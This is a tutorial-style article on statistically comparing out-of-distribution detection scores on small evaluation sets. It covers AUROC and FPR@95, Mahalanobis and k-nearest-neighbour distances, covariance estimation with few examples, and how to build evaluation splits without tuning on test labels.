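# Comparing out-of-distribution detection scores on small evaluation sets

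## What is measured when two detection scores are compared

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's reference data. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish ten kinds of animal and vehicle may receive a photograph of a house number. None of its ten answers is right, but deep neural networks tend to give one of them with high confidence. A detector can flag the input for a human to look at or make the system fall back on a more cautious policy (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*).

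Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors, which they compare on test inputs whose source they already know. Where OOD examples are scarce, there may be only a few dozen such inputs, so a lead of a few points may reflect either a better detector or chance in which inputs were sampled. Telling the two apart takes statistics, which make sense only once it is clear what the reported numbers measure.

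### Score, threshold and verdict

A detector begins by computing a score, a single number for each input. Papers differ on its direction; here a higher score always means a more anomalous input. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers, write the step from score to verdict as one rule:

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{OOD}), & S(x)\ge\lambda\\ 0\ (\text{ID}), & S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

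$S(x)$ is the score of input $x$, $\lambda$ is the threshold and $G(x)$ is the verdict. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the reference data.

A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging an ID input, or it can miss an OOD input. Raising the threshold $\lambda$ gives fewer false alarms but more misses (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*). A moderator who has to read every flagged message will want a high threshold. The operator of an autonomous ship will want a low one, because an unrecognised object may mean a collision. Someone who compares two scores usually cannot know who will use the detector, and so prefers a measure that covers all thresholds.

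Some users never set a threshold, so only the order of the scores matters for their purpose. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) describes a detector that orders messages for inspection by their distance from a set of non-toxic messages, with the most distant first. If toxic messages are closer to that set than harmless ones are, they end up at the back of the queue.

### Reference, development and evaluation data

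A sound comparison needs three separate datasets, and most types of mistake involve using one in place of another.

The reference set contains only ID examples, which provide the means, covariances or stored neighbours that a score uses to measure distance. Development data are labelled inputs, usually both ID and OOD, that the researcher may use to choose which layer of the model to read, how many neighbours to use, and whether large or small values count as anomalous. The evaluation split contains the ID and OOD inputs used to compare the finished scores. The researcher uses its labels to compute the result but may not base any choice about either score on them.

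Saghir's study of language models divides its data this way on a modest scale. For each task, it used 200 to 250 ID examples to fix the reference statistics and another 200 examples per class to pick nine of 21 candidate features. Saghir then froze those features and analysed further inputs that had not been used to choose them.

Zhang and colleagues list several earlier papers that tuned their detectors' adjustable parameters on the test samples, which makes the reported results too optimistic. Their benchmark reserves separate data for tuning. When CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten classes) is the ID source, they hold back 1,000 of its test images and 1,000 OOD images from 20 categories that do not occur in the OOD test data. Tuning on the test samples is more tempting when the evaluation split is small, because a setting that happens to suit a handful of inputs can look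 like a real improvement.

### AUROC as a count of pairs

Most comparisons report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector flags against the share of ID inputs it flags, at every threshold. With OOD as the positive class, the area is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, counting a tie as one half. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) already relied on this probabilistic interpretation.

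To estimate it from an evaluation split, pair every OOD input with every ID input and count the pairs in the right order. For $m$ OOD scores $u_i$ and $n$ ID scores $v_j$,

$$\widehat{\text{AUROC}}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\mathbf{1}(u_i>v_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(u_i=v_j)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four OOD inputs score 4, 6, 7 and 8. There are 16 pairs.

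| OOD score | ID scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 of 4 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 of 4 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 of 4 |

The total is 15 of 16, an AUROC of 0.94. If the OOD score of 4 were 0 instead, that input would lose all four of its pairs and the total would be 12 of 16, an AUROC of 0.75, so changing one input's score would lower AUROC by 0.19.

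In general, each OOD input is paired once with every ID input, so changing one OOD input's score can move AUROC by as much as $1/m$. That is 0.25 with four OOD inputs, 0.025 with forty and 0.001 with a thousand. Similarly, changing one ID input's score can move AUROC by as much as $1/n$.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the 8 in the table to 800 would not affect it. Two distances in different units can therefore be compared without conversion. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank OOD examples below in-distribution ones. Saghir found such a case with hate speech as the OOD class. On held-out messages, distance from the reference data reached an AUROC of only 0.444, although a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features. Reversing the order of the distance scores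 would give 0.556, but doing this after looking at the evaluation labels measures how well the two classes can be separated rather than testing the detector as specified beforehand.

AUROC also does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are in use. If 1 input in 100 is OOD, and a detector catches 60% of these while flagging 5% of ID inputs, then out of 10,000 inputs it raises 60 correct alarms and 495 false ones. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues also use the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the proportion of OOD inputs.

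### FPR@95 and its two meanings

Some papers also report how a score performs at one strict threshold. FPR@95 here means the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) uses this definition and reports values of 77% to 82% for four common scores on one image classifier, with ImageNet as the ID source and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD source.

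FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", so its meaning depends on which class is positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) took ID as positive, which gives the definition above, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. Hendrycks and colleagues took OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The *OpenOOD* benchmark treated ID as positive in 2022 (Yang, Wang and colleagues), but version 1.5 treats OOD as positive. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) complain that papers cite one another while swapping the two versions without saying so, and they add a subscript, ID or OOD, to show which class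 is positive.

The two versions of FPR@95 can give very different rates for the same scores. In the four-against-four example after the change, the ID scores are 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the OOD scores are 0, 6, 7 and 8. Four inputs cannot give exactly 95%, so the threshold has to cover all four. A threshold just above 5 accepts every ID input but also accepts one OOD input, for an FPR@95 of 25%. Catching every OOD input requires lowering the threshold to 0, which flags all four ID inputs and raises the rate to 100%.

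AUROC stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped, provided that the sign of the score is also reversed. Hendrycks and Gimpel express this as $P(S>E)=P(-E>-S)$. AUROC is also more stable than FPR@95 on a small split. With 40 ID inputs, the 95% threshold lies between the 38th and 39th ranked scores, so two or three unusual ID inputs can determine the detector's FPR@95.

### The running example

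An invented example compares two detection scores on 40 ID and 40 OOD inputs. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from a mean, with each direction scaled by how much the reference data vary along it. k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) distance is the distance to the k-th closest stored reference example. Both use the model's internal representation of the input, a list of numbers the model computes on the way to its output. Mahalanobis distance reaches an AUROC of 0.80 and kNN distance reaches 0.74. Is Mahalanobis distance the better score?

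Of the 1,600 pairs of one OOD input and one ID input, A puts 1,280 in the right order and B puts 1,184, a gap of 96. Each OOD input is in 40 pairs, so three OOD inputs that A ranks above every ID input and B ranks below every ID input would create a gap of 120 by themselves. Another draw of 40 OOD inputs might not include three like that, or might include three that favour B.

Four statistical terms help to put the question properly.

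- The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is nothing to find. In this case it states that A and B would have equal AUROCs if one could score unlimited inputs from the same two sources.
- The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a gap at least as large as the observed 0.06. This follows the American Statistical Association's general definition, which *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?* quotes.
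- A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for A's true lead over B. It comes from a procedure whose ranges would contain the true lead in 95% of repeated samples. If the interval includes zero, the data leave open which score is ahead.
- Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. If A's true lead were 0.06, how often would a test on 40 and 40 inputs find it?

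People misread p-values so often that the American Statistical Association published a list of principles in 2016. One of them, as summarized in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), is that a p-value does not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.03 would not mean a 3% chance that A and B are equally good. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, readers make somewhat fewer mistakes with confidence intervals, though many still overstate the certainty that a given interval contains the true value.

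Judging whether detection score A is better than detection score B requires knowing their AUROCs, how much each AUROC would vary from one split to the next, and how often A and B go wrong on the same inputs.

### Beating chance, beating a rival, being better in general

"Score A works better" can stand for at least three claims, and evidence for one of them often ends up as support for another.

The easiest claim to establish is that a score beats chance, which requires comparing only its own AUROC with 0.5. Testing two scores separately against chance doesn't show which one is better. For example, one score might have an AUROC of 0.62 with an interval from 0.51 to 0.73, and another 0.60 with an interval from 0.49 to 0.71. Only the first beats chance by the usual standard, but the two scores are nearly indistinguishable.

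When people say that A beats B on these inputs, they normally mean that A would also score higher on further inputs from the same two sources, with the same model, reference set and settings. The scores of 0.80 and 0.74 are enough to show that A did better on these inputs, but the broader claim requires an interval or a test for the difference itself. Saghir gives an interval for two trained readouts on online comments from a source that neither had seen. A classifier on the full set of features had an AUROC 0.031 higher than a simpler one that used only the distance. The interval ran from −0.030 to 0.078, so the simpler readout may well be just as good, and Saghir rightly calls the result inconclusive.

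The claim that A is better in general covers other OOD sources, other models and other ID data, and there is a theoretical reason to be wary of it. Paplhám and colleagues recall that the best possible score for telling two sources apart is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which measures how much more probable an input is under the OOD source than under the ID source. No other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. This ratio depends on the OOD source, so the best score is different for different kinds of anomaly.

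Experiments support this. Among texts of similar length in Saghir's development data, one fixed distance score reached 0.848 with spam as the OOD class but 0.395 with hate speech. Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods on image data and found that none was best on every dataset. kNN distance did remarkably well on the small datasets but had no clear advantage on the large ones. They suspect that inconsistent evaluation in earlier work is partly responsible. This is plausible, but the theory suggests that some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect evaluation.

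The running example uses one model, one ID source and one OOD source. Evaluating on forty thousand inputs from those two sources instead of forty would give a very precise estimate of the performance gap between Mahalanobis and kNN distance, but it would not show which score to use with other models or sources.

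## Computing the scores from a reference set

All the scores below compare a new input $x$ with $n$ reference examples. Let $h(x)$ be the input's representation at one layer of the model, and let $d$ be its number of dimensions. The scores differ in what they keep from the reference set: a mean and a covariance matrix, every representation, or a few summary statistics.

### Two points under two distances

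The simplest score is the Euclidean distance from $h(x)$ to the centroid, $\lVert h(x)-\mu\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the reference representations. This score weights all directions equally, even if the reference data vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another.

Suppose the representation has two dimensions. The reference data have mean (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second, and the dimensions are uncorrelated. Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation from the mean by the standard deviation in that dimension.

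| Input | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 |

Mahalanobis distance and Euclidean distance rank (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) in opposite orders. If (3, 0) is an ID input and (0, 1.5) is an OOD input, only Mahalanobis distance ranks them correctly. If the labels were swapped, only Euclidean distance would.

When dimensions are correlated, dividing each one by its own standard deviation is not enough. The general formula uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each dimension on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere:

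$$D^2(x)=(h(x)-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu).$$

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. Let $u_i$ be the principal components of the reference data, which are perpendicular directions ordered from most to least variance, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along each. Then

$$D^2(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},\qquad y_i=u_i^\top(h(x)-\mu).$$

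A small $\lambda_i$ makes even a slight deviation count heavily. Most papers leave the distance squared, which changes no ranking and so no AUROC.

### Four versions of Mahalanobis distance

The version that most later papers build on comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It needs class labels for the reference set. For each class $c$ with $n_c$ examples, compute a mean $\mu_c$. Then subtract from each example the mean of its own class, and pool what remains into one covariance matrix for all classes:

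$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h(x_i),\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top.$$

In this formula $y_i$ is the class label of example $i$. The score is the squared distance to the closest class mean:

$$S(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

Lee and colleagues negated the score because they wanted a confidence measure that is high for normal inputs. Anyone who copies their code into a comparison where higher means more anomalous has to remove the minus sign.

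Their justification rests on the softmax, the usual last step of a classifier, which turns its outputs into class probabilities. If the representations of each class followed a Gaussian distribution, and all classes shared one covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, since a softmax classifier can work well on representations that are far from Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested each class of their own model's representations for normality, and the test rejected the Gaussian assumption. The score can still be useful as a distance, but these problems weaken its theoretical justification.

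The single-mean version ignores classes. It uses the mean of all the reference examples and their covariance around that mean, as in the formula for $D^2$ above. Kamoi and Kobayashi tried it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD source. It reached an AUROC of 0.939, the same as the version with class means. To locate the signal, they split the sum over principal components in two. The first nine of 512 components explained about 70% of the variance and were enough to classify the images with 94.1% accuracy, but the class-mean distance along those nine reached an AUROC of only 0.88. The other 503 components gave 20.5% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.94. So in this experiment, nearly all of the detection signal was available in components that each explain little variance and barely help to tell the classes apart.

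The relative version subtracts a background distance. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposed it for near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the ID data and which the plain distance often misses. With $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ as the mean and covariance of the whole reference set regardless of class, the score is

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)-(h(x)-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_0).$$

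Along a direction where all class means coincide, the two covariances agree and the two terms cancel, so the score comes mostly from directions that separate the classes. The cancellation may remove noise when an OOD input resembles a known class, but it also removes much of the signal that Kamoi and Kobayashi found with house numbers. The subtraction has to use squared distances, because taking square roots before subtracting can change the ranking. If the reference set has no classes, there is only one mean, so both terms are identical and every input scores zero. The relative version then needs a separate, broader set of examples for the background.

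Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, change the representation before any fitting takes place. They divide each one by its Euclidean length,

$$z(x)=\frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert},$$

and compute means, covariance and distances from $z$ instead of $h$. The representations (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only direction counts.

The lengths of representations vary far more, both between and within classes, than Gaussians with a shared covariance would allow. In one image classifier, SwinV2-B, inputs with long representations received high scores and inputs with short ones received low scores, whether they were ID or OOD. Plain black or single-coloured images cause little activity in a network and have short representations, which explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes fail to flag them as OOD. On NINCO, a set of OOD images from which its makers removed ID objects,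 scaling representations to the same length cut this classifier's FPR@95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. This normalisation helped in 41 of 44 models. Two of the three exceptions came from a training recipe that already produces representations of fairly even length, so there was little to correct.

### k-nearest-neighbour distance

kNN distance involves no covariance matrix and no assumption about the shape of the data. Sun and colleagues compute it in three steps.

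1. Divide the representation of every reference example by its length and store the results $z_1,\dots,z_n$.
2. Divide the new input's representation by its length to get $z(x)$, and compute its Euclidean distance to each stored example.
3. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and take the $k$-th as the score.

The score is $S_k(x)=\lVert z(x)-z_{(k)}\rVert$, where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored example. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so ranking by distance gives the same order as ranking by angle.

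Without the normalisation in the first two steps, FPR@95 rose by 61 percentage points on their ImageNet model. ID images tended to have longer representations than OOD images, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Müller and Hein found no general rule about which group has longer representations, but both papers attribute errors to representation length.

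The score gives a rough estimate of density. If the ball that just reaches the $k$-th neighbour is small, the reference data are dense around the input. For vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the density is roughly proportional to $k/(n\,S_k^{\,d-1})$, which falls as the distance grows. kNN distance can therefore handle distributions whose shape a single mean cannot capture. Suppose half the reference examples lie near −5 on a line and half near +5. An input at 0 is at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, although the nearest reference example is about 5 away. But kNN distance does not rescale directions, so in the two-dimensional example, a small deviation along the low-variance dimension would barely change the score unless the researcher standardised both dimensions first.

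A small $k$ makes the score depend on one or two stored examples, which may be unusual. A large $k$ reduces this dependence but draws on examples farther from the input. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose among them with a validation procedure from earlier work. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, which each had 50,000 reference images, and 1,000 for ImageNet, which had about a million. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet images, the best $k$ fell proportionally, to 10.

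These settings range from one neighbour per 1,000 reference examples to one per 250. With 200 reference examples, the same proportions give a $k$ of 0.2 to 0.8, so they suggest only that $k$ should be small. A $k$ of 1 is the closest match, and a $k$ of 10 would already take in 5% of the reference set. Some papers average the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours instead of using the distance to the $k$-th. Sun and colleagues found that this made little difference on ImageNet when they chose the best $k$ for each variant.

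### Other latent deviations

Standardised per-dimension deviation is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. It is usually calculated as $\sqrt{\sum_j t_j^2}$, where $t_j=(h_j(x)-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of dimension $j$ in the reference set. Saghir's adaptation of an earlier score follows that score's released code and uses $\sqrt{\sum_j t_j^4}$ instead. An input that is 3 standard deviations off in one dimension and an input that is 1 off in each of nine dimensions both score 3 under the usual formula. With fourth powers they score 9 and 3, because a single extreme dimension gets much more weight.

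Another score measures what the main principal components leave out. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, keep enough components to explain a fixed fraction of the variance and project each representation onto them. With the retained components as the columns of a matrix $U$, the length of the remainder is

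$$S_{\text{res}}(x)=\lVert (I-UU^\top)(h(x)-\mu)\rVert.$$

A detector named ViM adds this residual length to a classifier's outputs, as if it were the output for one more class.

In the two-dimensional example, the first component explains 4/4.25, or 94%, of the variance. A threshold of 90% keeps only that component, so (3, 0) has a residual of 0 and (0, 1.5) has a residual of 1.5. A threshold of 95% keeps both components, so every input has a residual of 0. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried the opposite, a Mahalanobis distance along the top components only. With only the first component kept, that distance would be 1.5 for (3, 0) and 0 for (0, 1.5).

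The local outlier factor, which Johnston and colleagues also tested, compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. Let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ stored examples closest to $x$, let $\operatorname{dist}(x,z)$ be the distance between two representations, and let $r_k(z)$ be the distance from a stored example $z$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. Then

$$\rho(x)=\left[\frac1k\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}\max\{r_k(z),\,\operatorname{dist}(x,z)\}\right]^{-1},\qquad \text{LOF}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(x)}.$$

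The first quantity is a local density, and taking the maximum keeps it from becoming extremely large when two points almost coincide. A factor near 1 means that the input lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and larger values mean that it is more isolated than they are. An input at a distance of 2 from its nearest examples is therefore unremarkable in a sparse region of the reference set but suspicious next to a tight cluster, whereas kNN distance gives it the same score in both cases.

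All of these scores read a single layer. Others summarise how a representation changes from one layer to the next. A language model holds one vector for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. If $h_l^{(t)}$ is the vector of token $t$ at layer $l$, and the text has $T$ tokens, the average agreement in direction between adjacent layers is

$$c_l(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\!\left(h_l^{(t)},h_{l+1}^{(t)}\right).$$

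The quantity $1-c_l$ then measures how sharply the representation turns. Saghir computes these values for every pair of adjacent layers, leaving out the last token, and reduces them to features such as their minimum or their average over the last third of the layers. Saghir also adds features for token spread and for the model's internal components. These features alone don't define what is normal, so Saghir computes the anomaly score as a single-mean Mahalanobis distance over nine of them.

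An alternative is to compute a distance $D_l(x)$ from the reference data at each layer and average its absolute changes:

$$S_{\text{vol}}(x)=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\left|D_{l+1}(x)-D_l(x)\right|,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. An input that is equally far from the reference data at every layer scores zero here, however far that is.

### Too few examples for a covariance matrix

A covariance matrix for $d$ dimensions contains $d(d+1)/2$ separate numbers, which is 131,328 when $d$ is 512. A reference set of 200 examples is too small to determine them. Once their mean is subtracted, 200 points vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 313 of the 512 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero. Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so the inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ it requires does not exist. If each class's own mean is subtracted instead, the points vary in at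 most 200 directions minus the number of classes.

The inverse exists when there are more examples than dimensions, but it can still be inaccurate. With 200 examples in 100 dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian whose true variance is 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts estimated variances between about 0.09 and 2.9. A deviation along the direction with the smallest estimate then counts more than ten times as much as it should, because of chance in the reference sample. This error is worst in the low-variance directions, which carried the signal in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment.

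The same example shows why ID evaluation inputs must not come from the reference set. Because the covariance was fitted to the reference examples, their average squared distance from their own mean is exactly 100, the number of dimensions. For fresh ID inputs from the same Gaussian, the expected value is about 205. If a researcher used the reference examples as the ID group, even fresh ID inputs labelled "OOD" would look anomalous. kNN distance has a similar flaw, since a stored example is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero.

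There are three common remedies for a covariance that is singular or badly estimated.

| Remedy | Direction without variance in the reference set | Choice it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge or shrinkage | Receives an artificial variance | Its strength |
| Projection | Drops out of the score | The number of components |
| Diagonal covariance | Matters only if a whole coordinate is constant | The coordinate system and a minimum variance |

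A ridge adds a constant $\gamma$ to every variance, replacing $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma+\gamma I$. Shrinkage blends $\Sigma$ with a simpler matrix, often one that has the average variance in every direction. Both make the matrix invertible, but the amount of ridge or shrinkage can change how points are ranked. In the two-dimensional example, a ridge of 1 makes (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) tie, because their squared distances are 9/5 and 2.25/1.25, which both equal 1.8. A smaller ridge keeps the Mahalanobis ranking, while a larger one restores the Euclidean ranking. Blending with the average variance has the same effect, and the points tie when the average gets a weight of 32%.

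A very weak ridge has the opposite problem. With $\gamma=0.001$, a deviation of 0.1 in a direction that the reference set never covered adds 10 to the squared distance. With 313 such directions, the score would mostly measure deviations that the reference set gives no information about. Saghir uses this value of $\gamma$, but with nine standardised features and at least 200 reference examples, so the ridge only guards against numerical problems.

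Projection avoids the division by zero by discarding the directions in which the trusted examples don't vary. Johnston and colleagues did this for one of their scores, a likelihood ratio, because they had few examples relative to the number of dimensions in their language models. After projection, an input that deviates only in the discarded directions gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero. The residual score measures those deviations, so a researcher who projects can report it alongside the Mahalanobis distance. Discarding components with small but nonzero variance as well reduces noise, though Kamoi and Kobayashi's evidence suggests that those components may be the most useful.

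A diagonal covariance needs only $d$ variances, which 200 examples can estimate fairly well. Johnston and colleagues used one for the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. However, a diagonal covariance ignores correlations between dimensions. Suppose two dimensions each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same diagonal distance of 1.41, but their full Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because the two dimensions rarely vary in opposite directions in the reference data.

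A coordinate that is constant in the reference set has a standard deviation of zero, so standardising it requires a separate rule. Saghir's code sets the standard deviation to 1 in one score and applies a minimum variance of $10^{-10}$ in another. A deviation of 0.01 therefore gives a squared standardised deviation of 0.0001 under the first rule and 1,000,000 under the second.

kNN distance involves no inverse, which Sun and colleagues count among its advantages. It does not escape the shortage of examples, since 200 points leave most of a 512-dimensional space empty and the nearest stored example may be far from a perfectly ordinary input. How much each score moves when someone draws a new reference set is a matter for repeated draws, which a later section takes up.

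### A farther centre with lower scores

Distance scores assume that OOD inputs lie farther from the reference data than in-distribution inputs do. A short identity shows how this can be true of the OOD group as a whole even when it is false for most of its members.

Take any group of inputs with mean representation $\nu$ and covariance $C$, and measure squared distance from a fixed reference mean $\mu$ with a fixed matrix $P=\Sigma^{-1}$. Write each deviation as the sum of two steps, $h-\mu=(h-\nu)+(\nu-\mu)$. Multiplying out gives

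$$(h-\mu)^\top P(h-\mu)=(h-\nu)^\top P(h-\nu)+2(h-\nu)^\top P(\nu-\mu)+(\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu).$$

Now average over the group. The middle term vanishes because $h-\nu$ averages to zero. The first term averages to $\operatorname{tr}(PC)$, where the trace tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is

$$\operatorname{mean}\,D^2=\underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{centre}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{tr}(PC)}_{\text{spread}}.$$

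This split holds for any distribution with finite variances, but only for distance from one fixed mean. A score that uses the distance to the closest of several class means does not split as simply.

This example uses two dimensions, scaled so that $P$ is the identity matrix. The ID group is centred at (0, 0) with variance 1 in each dimension. The OOD group is centred at (1, 0) with variance 0.25 in each dimension.

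| Group | Centre term | Spread term | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| OOD | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The OOD centre is farther away, but the OOD inputs are closer on average. If both groups are Gaussian, the AUROC is 0.46. Adding dimensions makes this worse, because each one adds to the spread term. With ten dimensions and the same centres and variances, the means are 10 for ID and 3.5 for OOD.

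This happened with the hate-speech messages that Saghir's distance score ranked backwards. Their centre term was 0.38 higher than that of the ordinary messages, but their spread term was 2.08 lower. Switching to a neighbour-based score may not help, because a tight OOD group can lie in a dense part of the reference data. Saghir found the same geometry in ironic tweets, where the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours also gave an AUROC below 0.5.

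The identity describes average squared distances, so it does not determine AUROC, which is the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which the OOD input has the larger distance. If every ID input has a squared distance of 2, nine of ten OOD inputs have 1, and the other has 100, the OOD mean is 10.9 but the AUROC is 0.1. The centre and spread terms can therefore suggest why a score failed, but AUROC has to be computed from the pairs.

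### Decisions to fix before looking at test labels

The name "Mahalanobis distance" covers several versions of a score. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, which used the same model and test images throughout, the basic formula reached an AUROC of 0.939. Nudging each input slightly towards its closest class before scoring raised this to 0.983, combining several layers instead raised it to 0.984, and doing both raised it to 0.991. Gaps this large between versions of one score exceed many published gaps between different scores, so researchers have to state which version they use and settle its details before anyone sees the evaluation labels.

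The first choice is which layer to compute the score from. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often did better than the last one, depending on the OOD source. They combined layers using weights fitted with a classifier on labelled validation inputs. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) omits this step because the best weights require OOD examples, and earlier studies had reported that such tuning ties a detector to the OOD examples in the validation set. Lee and colleagues had already argued that ID training data can be enough for the tuning. Either way, both scores in a comparison should have access to the same development data. If a Mahalanobis distance with fitted layer weights is compared with a kNN distance at a default layer, the result partly reflects which score was tuned with labels.

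With a language model, the researcher must also choose how to pool a text's token vectors into one vector. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a local anomaly. If 5 tokens out of 200 shift by some amount, the average shifts by a fortieth of that amount. Using only the last token avoids this dilution but depends on that token's vector reflecting the rest of the text. With an image network, the researcher must make the same choice for positions in the image, and Lee and colleagues average over them.

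Normalising the representations involves choosing whether to divide each one by its length, whether to standardise each dimension, and which to do first. The original methods compute Mahalanobis distance on raw representations and kNN distance on normalised ones, so a difference between their results may come from the normalisation alone. Computing both on the same normalised representations helps show whether the difference comes from the normalisation or from the distances themselves.

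A researcher with OOD development data can use it to choose $k$, the strength of regularisation, the number of retained components and the minimum variance, and then freeze them. Without such data, it is safer to write down one value for each in advance, such as $k=5$ or a fixed shrinkage weight, and to report a few alternatives without picking the best.

The last decision is whether a higher score means a more or less anomalous input. Higher seems the obvious choice for a distance, but the direction is much less clear for a summary of change across layers, because an unusual input could make the representation move more or less than usual. If the researcher picks the direction from the evaluation labels, the reported AUROC can never fall below 0.5, and a score with no information would average about 0.55 on 40 ID and 40 OOD inputs.

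## Building the evaluation split

After specifying both scores, the researcher has to assemble the ID and OOD inputs on which to compare them. This should happen before anyone computes a score on those inputs, because someone who corrects the split afterwards can easily favour one score without meaning to.

### Which inputs count as OOD

A split supports claims only about the kind of OOD input it contains, so the researcher should first describe that kind in writing, including the source, the labelling rule and any exclusions. One of Saghir's tests uses Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. Comments rated 0.10 or lower are ID, and comments rated 0.80 or higher are OOD. The test excludes texts shorter than six tokens and comments rated between the two thresholds, although a moderator would have to deal with those comments too. The AUROC therefore measures detection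 only on clear cases of at least six tokens.

The choice of OOD classes can make the task easy or hard. In an example from *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025), a model's ID classes include Cockers and Labradors. Birds would be easy OOD inputs for it and huskies much harder ones. When classes form a hierarchy, the paper recommends taking some OOD classes from every broader group, so that the split includes close relatives of the ID classes. Gaps in the reference set can also cause false alarms. If Shih Tzus count as ID but the reference set has none, a detector may flag them as OOD.

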